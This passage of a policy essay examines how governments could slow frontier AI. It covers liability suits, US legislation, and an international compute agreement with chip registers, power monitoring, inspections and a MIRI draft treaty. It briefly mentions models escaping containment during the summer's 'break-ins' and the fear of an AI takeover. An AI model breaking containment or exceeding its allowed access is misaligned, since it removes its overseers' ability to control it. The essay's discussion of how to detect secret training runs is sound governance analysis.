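Voluntary audits can inform the public and other companies. However, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a fair objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. Bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties, and evaluators who are there only at a company's invitation have no similar backing.

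The European Commission can penalize a company and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The threat of losing that market might make a company hesitate to train a model it could not sell there. But the AI Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run abroad, and the Commission might be unable to act against a company that built a model only for its own research.

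State laws don't fill the gap, because California's SB 53 and the similar RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois mostly require disclosure, audits and incident reports. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to publish a safety plan, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a company that publishes an alarming plan and follows it.

A president might try to use emergency powers written for other purposes. Biden's order that developers share test results relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry. Using it to stop production would stretch the law considerably, and a company would challenge the move at once. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would forbid such attempts. No AI law in the United States or the EU now expressly allows a government to stop a training run, and the most plausible way to stop one is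 to ask a court.

### Liability and the November lawsuits

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. It already applies, requires no new agency, and can make a company slow down without anyone deciding how fast AI should advance. Amodei wants any federal law to leave it intact. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think liability isn't enough on its own.

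One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Roughly:

expected cost to the company = chance of the harm × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and the run would look worthwhile to it if it expected $20 billion in profit. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The problem is worst for the harms that supporters of a deadline fear most, because there would be no court to award damages after an AI takeover.

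A court can also order a company to stop doing something before more harm occurs. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, asks for such an order. If he wins, a judge could require the company to isolate its tests or change how it supervises agents. A judge might also forbid certain kinds of training until OpenAI had repaired its safeguards. That restriction would go well beyond the usual nuisance case, and most judges would hesitate to design safety rules for a technology they don't know. Courts can issue temporary orders within weeks when a plaintiff shows that serious harm is likely, so a suit could in principle bind a company sooner than any new law.

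Several nonprofits sued five AI companies the same month, also seeking court-ordered limits. Private plaintiffs usually have a harder task than a state because they generally have to show an injury of their own, and the risk of a future catastrophe is spread over everyone. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Both suits are at an early stage, and appeals could take years.

The bills in Washington would affect cases like Bonta's differently. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and reporting duties on AI developers, but it preserves general laws such as those he relies on. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. In a later essay, Amodei takes the opposite position, that federal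 law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. It is not yet clear which position Anthropic will lobby for in the next Congress.

### What could pass from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

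The new majority improves the prospects of a strong bill but can't enact one alone. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, and then the president has to sign. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Trump has shown he will accept voluntary reviews, an accord that includes outside auditors, and an order meant to curtail state AI laws. The bill he would most readily sign would therefore make the accord's audits compulsory and override state AI laws.

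Many Democrats like that second part least. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws, but its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while companies would have a year to publish the federal safety framework. California might therefore have to stop enforcing SB 53 months before anything replaced it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

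Requirements for audits and incident reports look most likely to become law in 2027, because they have sponsors in both parties and resemble what the companies have already promised. A power to halt models could pass with them. Trump's own Commerce Secretary would hold that power, which might make Trump more willing to sign the bill and Democrats less willing to support it. A legal waiting period is possible later in the year if someone drafts it soon. Trump will almost certainly not sign Sanders and Casar's ban unless a disaster changes his mind. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. They will have to choose between a strong text that Trump would veto and a weaker one that he would sign.

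They could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within nine days. Members of both parties voted to override him because they wanted the rest of the bill, and AI limits could pass in the same way if enough Republicans were willing to tolerate them.

Even if Congress moved as fast in 2027 as California did with SB 53, Trump would not sign a new FRONTIER Act until around the end of September. The Secretary could halt a model from that day, but companies would have until September 2028 to complete their first compulsory audit. That is four months after the end of the 18-month period in which Christiano thinks AI smarter than people might arrive.

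## International agreement and how compliance could be checked

A US order to halt AI development would not bind developers in China, so a slowdown in both countries would require an agreement between their governments. Each would want to detect any cheating before the other gained much from it. To do so, each would need to know where the other's advanced chips are, what its large data centres are being used for, and whether its researchers are secretly finding ways to manage with fewer chips.

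The fullest design for such an agreement is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), on which Barnett based his account of the closing window. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals. The proposals concentrate on chips that inspectors have already located, which are the easiest to control because somebody can always cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

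### Finding the chips

A chip register would list the owner, location and chip serial numbers of every large cluster. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip before anyone bought it.

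Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only about 15%. It searched only for the largest sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest. Roughly a million chips would still be impossible to locate.

No international register of AI chips exists, but export officials already do similar checks on a small scale when they visit foreign buyers to confirm that they still have the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a newer method, the random return request, which requires a buyer to send back particular chips at short notice. A buyer who has smuggled those chips elsewhere cannot do this. Such checks would also give governments practice for a wider agreement.

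Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for 6,000 to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, usually needs cooling towers or big chillers, even though the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since a hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size.

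Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated that 16 H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a constant load of that size stands out if it has its own meter. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load that steady.

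Utilities already use this kind of analysis to detect electricity theft. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that each drew roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The provincial utility compared the power leaving its substations with its customers' meter readings and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. The method depends on trustworthy meter readings, so the American government could use it at home but could hardly accept China's own readings as proof of Chinese compliance.

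### Checking what a data centre is doing

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre serving customers from one training a new model.

Inspectors would start by counting the chips in each data center and monitoring its entrances. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves as highly feasible in under two years. American and Soviet inspectors did much the same at each other's missile factories. Cameras inside the data center would show whether anyone had removed or altered a chip.

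Inspectors could look for signs of AI training by metering a data centre's power supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Power use is less regular when the chips are answering customers' requests, which arrive unevenly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for the training pattern and worked out what an operator would have to give up to hide it. They tested the detector on simulated power data, so it is still a prototype.

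Records of training runs would let inspectors check the operator's own account. The operator saves the code, the data and a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training on trusted chips and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the operator has falsified a share f of the intervals and inspectors repeat m of them:

chance of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

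If 5% of the intervals are false, repeating the calculations for 59 intervals picked at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval. Researchers have published methods for this kind of check, but the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors would therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, which leaves a little room to cheat.

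Engineers could also design chips to report their location, or to stop working unless an authority renews their licence. Monitoring them would take fewer inspectors. Until such chips exist, inspectors can require an operator to switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify, and then check that the chips stay off.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the most demanding level of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart and watching for active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

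### Looking for secret research

Researchers can try a new idea with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. Some ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger experiments that are easier to detect, but by then they have already made much of the progress.

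Most of Scher's 28 possible checks therefore involve people. He thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and resident auditors could watch the AI companies from inside. Whistleblowers could receive rewards like those from the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a government's secret project needs safety more than money, so the MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

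Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall at most tenfold in ten years, instead of tenfold every year. This estimate is less reliable because AI does a growing share of the research. Copies of a model are much harder to find than a team of people, and there would be no whistleblowers among them.

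The table gives the status of each check. The times for the register are the MIRI team's estimates. The times for limits built into chips come from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which Scher and colleagues cite. The report's times allow for a capable state secretly trying to break the limits.

| Check | State of development | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | In use for export controls and arms treaties | Ready now |
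| Satellite search for large sites | In use | Ready now |
| Register of AI chips | Sales records exist, but no international register | Days for clusters of 10,000 chips, 100 days for 100 chips, two years for 16 |
| Joint monitoring of doors, with cameras | In use at nuclear sites, and earlier at missile factories | Under two years |
| Search of electricity records | In use against power theft | Depends on access to meters |
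| Detecting training from power use | Prototype | Uncertain |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Prototype | Uncertain |
| Limits built into chips | Prototype | Months for weak versions, two to five years for secure ones |
| Whistleblower rewards | In use in American finance | As long as a law takes |

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They propose a coalition led by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. A technical body under the council would organise inspections.

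| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban deliberately starts below the present frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit by mid-2025, but could not train them much further.

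Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and move these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the team itself expects to reach clusters of around 16 chips only in the second year.

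The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model outside monitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would set its own penalties.

A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. Countries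 that never joined would face the same threat. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large clusters.

### Criticisms of the draft

The procedure for challenge inspections has a serious flaw because the council has to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The team modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the data that the technical body collects and letting them rely on their own spies. But a government whose request was vetoed would have few options except sanctions, withdrawal or force.

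Force is the most dangerous part of the design. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate despite having promised years earlier not to. The evidence of a violation could also be wrong. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force anyway and that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. They base the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but treating a training run as an armed attack would require a very broad reading of that phrase.

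One of the team's assumptions is also out of date. Their draft leaves existing models in use because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The team wrote that if a model could already do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A year later Claude was already leading part of Anthropic's AI research. An agreement signed now would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes, and the team is unsure how well anyone could do it.

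The team accepts the risk that a government would misuse its lists of large computers and leading researchers because they think the alternative, superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people, is worse. Their case for the whole plan starts from a 10% chance of human extinction, which they consider intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would probably not accept decades without better AI to avoid it.

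### How many chips a secret run would need

The number of chips that a secret training run needs depends on how long its owner is willing to wait:

chips = operations needed ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

Parshall assumes that an H100 does about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate requires training in low-precision 8-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the chip counts below would double. He puts the longest run worth starting under an agreement at about two years, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a slow run. At today's rate of progress this happens after about four and a half months, but an agreement that slowed progress would give cheats longer.

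| Size of run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 150 | 0.2 MW | 20 | 0.03 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 1,500 | 2.4 MW | 200 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 15,000 | 24 MW | 2,000 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 150,000 | 240 MW | 20,000 | 32 MW |

Satellites should find any site above 10 megawatts unless somebody has gone to great lengths to disguise it. A ban starting at 10²⁷ operations, as Miotti and Aguirre have each proposed, would therefore be fairly easy to police. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that, so such a ban would hardly restrain today's companies. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would restrain them, but it would be harder to enforce because a cheat could exceed it in 100 days with equipment that fits in a couple of shipping containers.

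A cheat could also divide a larger run among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that this can defeat every existing or proposed threshold, but that chip registers, whistleblowers and inspections together can restore control. Parshall worked out how many inspections it would take in the United States. He assumes that the cheat hides 16 chips at a time inside businesses that use at least five times as much power, of which there are about 235,000. If inspectors visit V of those N businesses at random and k of them hide chips:

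chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − V/N)ᵏ

A two-year training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 131 hiding places. Inspectors would need about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one, which is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 hiding places, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 visits a year. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, which needs two hiding places, the same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year.

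In Gan's example of a race between two countries, a 32% chance of being caught in time was enough to make cheating unattractive, so inspectors may not need a 95% chance of catching a violation. For the 10²⁵ FLOP training run, a 32% chance would take only about 3,400 visits a year.

However, these are a government's inspections of its own territory. The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors 20 challenge inspections a year. If China had as many possible hiding places as the United States, 40 random visits over two years would have about a 2% chance of exposing the run of 10²⁶. Foreign inspectors would need to know where to look, and they would most likely learn that from a person. Each of the 131 businesses has a manager or an electrician who might notice the equipment. If one person at each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them did.

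### Chips, plutonium and software

The usual model for AI inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Its inspectors check each country's records of its nuclear material against what they find. The same method suits AI chips, which are expensive, countable and very hard to make in secret. The IAEA also provides a precedent for inspections in Taiwan, which is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts the agency's inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

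The resemblance between AI chips and plutonium has limits. Plutonium gives off radiation, and inspectors can pick up traces of it with a cloth long after someone has moved it, but a chip in a warehouse gives off nothing they could detect. Millions of AI chips are also in ordinary commercial use, while few businesses need plutonium. The IAEA has for decades counted eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability may be falling tenfold a year.

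Software is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the radiation from their warheads. No instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous, and research into how models work internally has not produced a test that all experts would accept. A trained model is also easy to copy, so an agreement has to control the chips before the model is trained.

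Nuclear inspection has worked imperfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. The world has survived those failures, but the MIRI team thinks it could not survive even one superintelligence built too early. If so, AI inspectors would need a better record than the IAEA's, while monitoring material that is harder to trace.

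### What states and scientists have asked for

Most of the leaders who spoke at the UN in September 2026 wanted much less than this. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the week began with a warning from the UN's scientific panel that current safeguards are "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. That Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that countries should license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and bar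 any company that failed basic safety requirements from their markets.

Two weeks earlier, Stanciuc reports, Volker Türk had addressed his call for red lines to the countries that host AI developers and those in the supply chain. In the supply chain, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make access to chips or chip-making equipment conditional on compliance, even if the two leading powers did nothing. Türk also said that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" and that his office would approach the companies directly.

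On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record every containment failure, according to Constantin. Their proposal responds to the summer's break-ins and would not limit how powerful a model may be. It could work without finding every chip, since the inspectors would visit well-known companies. In 2024 another group of scientists had asked for a body to ensure that states registered models and set "tripwires", as Fortune (2024) reported. The 2024 request went further than October's because tripwires are a kind of trigger.

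AI company staff want governments to be able to slow AI development before they decide whether to. A July petition, whose signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's head of research, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Euronews (2026)). The unfinished checks in the table above are tools of this kind.

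### Legal routes

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts. Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. Governments can take several routes, which differ mainly in speed and in how many countries must consent.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a framework convention, in which countries first accept general duties and later add protocols with precise limits. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries can join such a convention before they agree on limits, but they can also stop at the general duties. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* favours narrow agreements on separate problems, beginning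 with AI in armed conflict, because countries can bargain more easily over one problem at a time. A narrow agreement on isolating dangerous tests would suit the scientists' October letter.

The Security Council could act faster than any treaty conference. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require national controls on large AI clusters, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. The United States and China could also make their own deal. An American president can sign an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but the next president can abandon it as easily.

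Inspection would be contentious on every route. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the intrusiveness of monitoring among the main obstacles to advanced AI agreements, even when countries negotiate in good faith after a crisis. Military and intelligence agencies also own large computing clusters. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at these sites, though a government could probably hide a secret project most easily there.

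### Washington and Beijing

The United States opposes international control of AI. President Trump has rejected any "globalist scheme", but this leaves room for deals with individual countries, and his government has agreed to a narrow one with China on AI incidents. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China is more supportive of international institutions. It favours a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The proposal covers cooperation and access to the technology, but does not commit China to limiting training or admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. A Chinese government might also suspect that a compute limit would preserve America's lead in chips, while an American government might suspect that a pause would let China catch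 up.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan, and they suggest reaching it in stages. The two countries would start with joint declarations and early research on inspection methods, then tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. They would test the inspections before agreeing to any limit. The incident deal belongs to the first stage.
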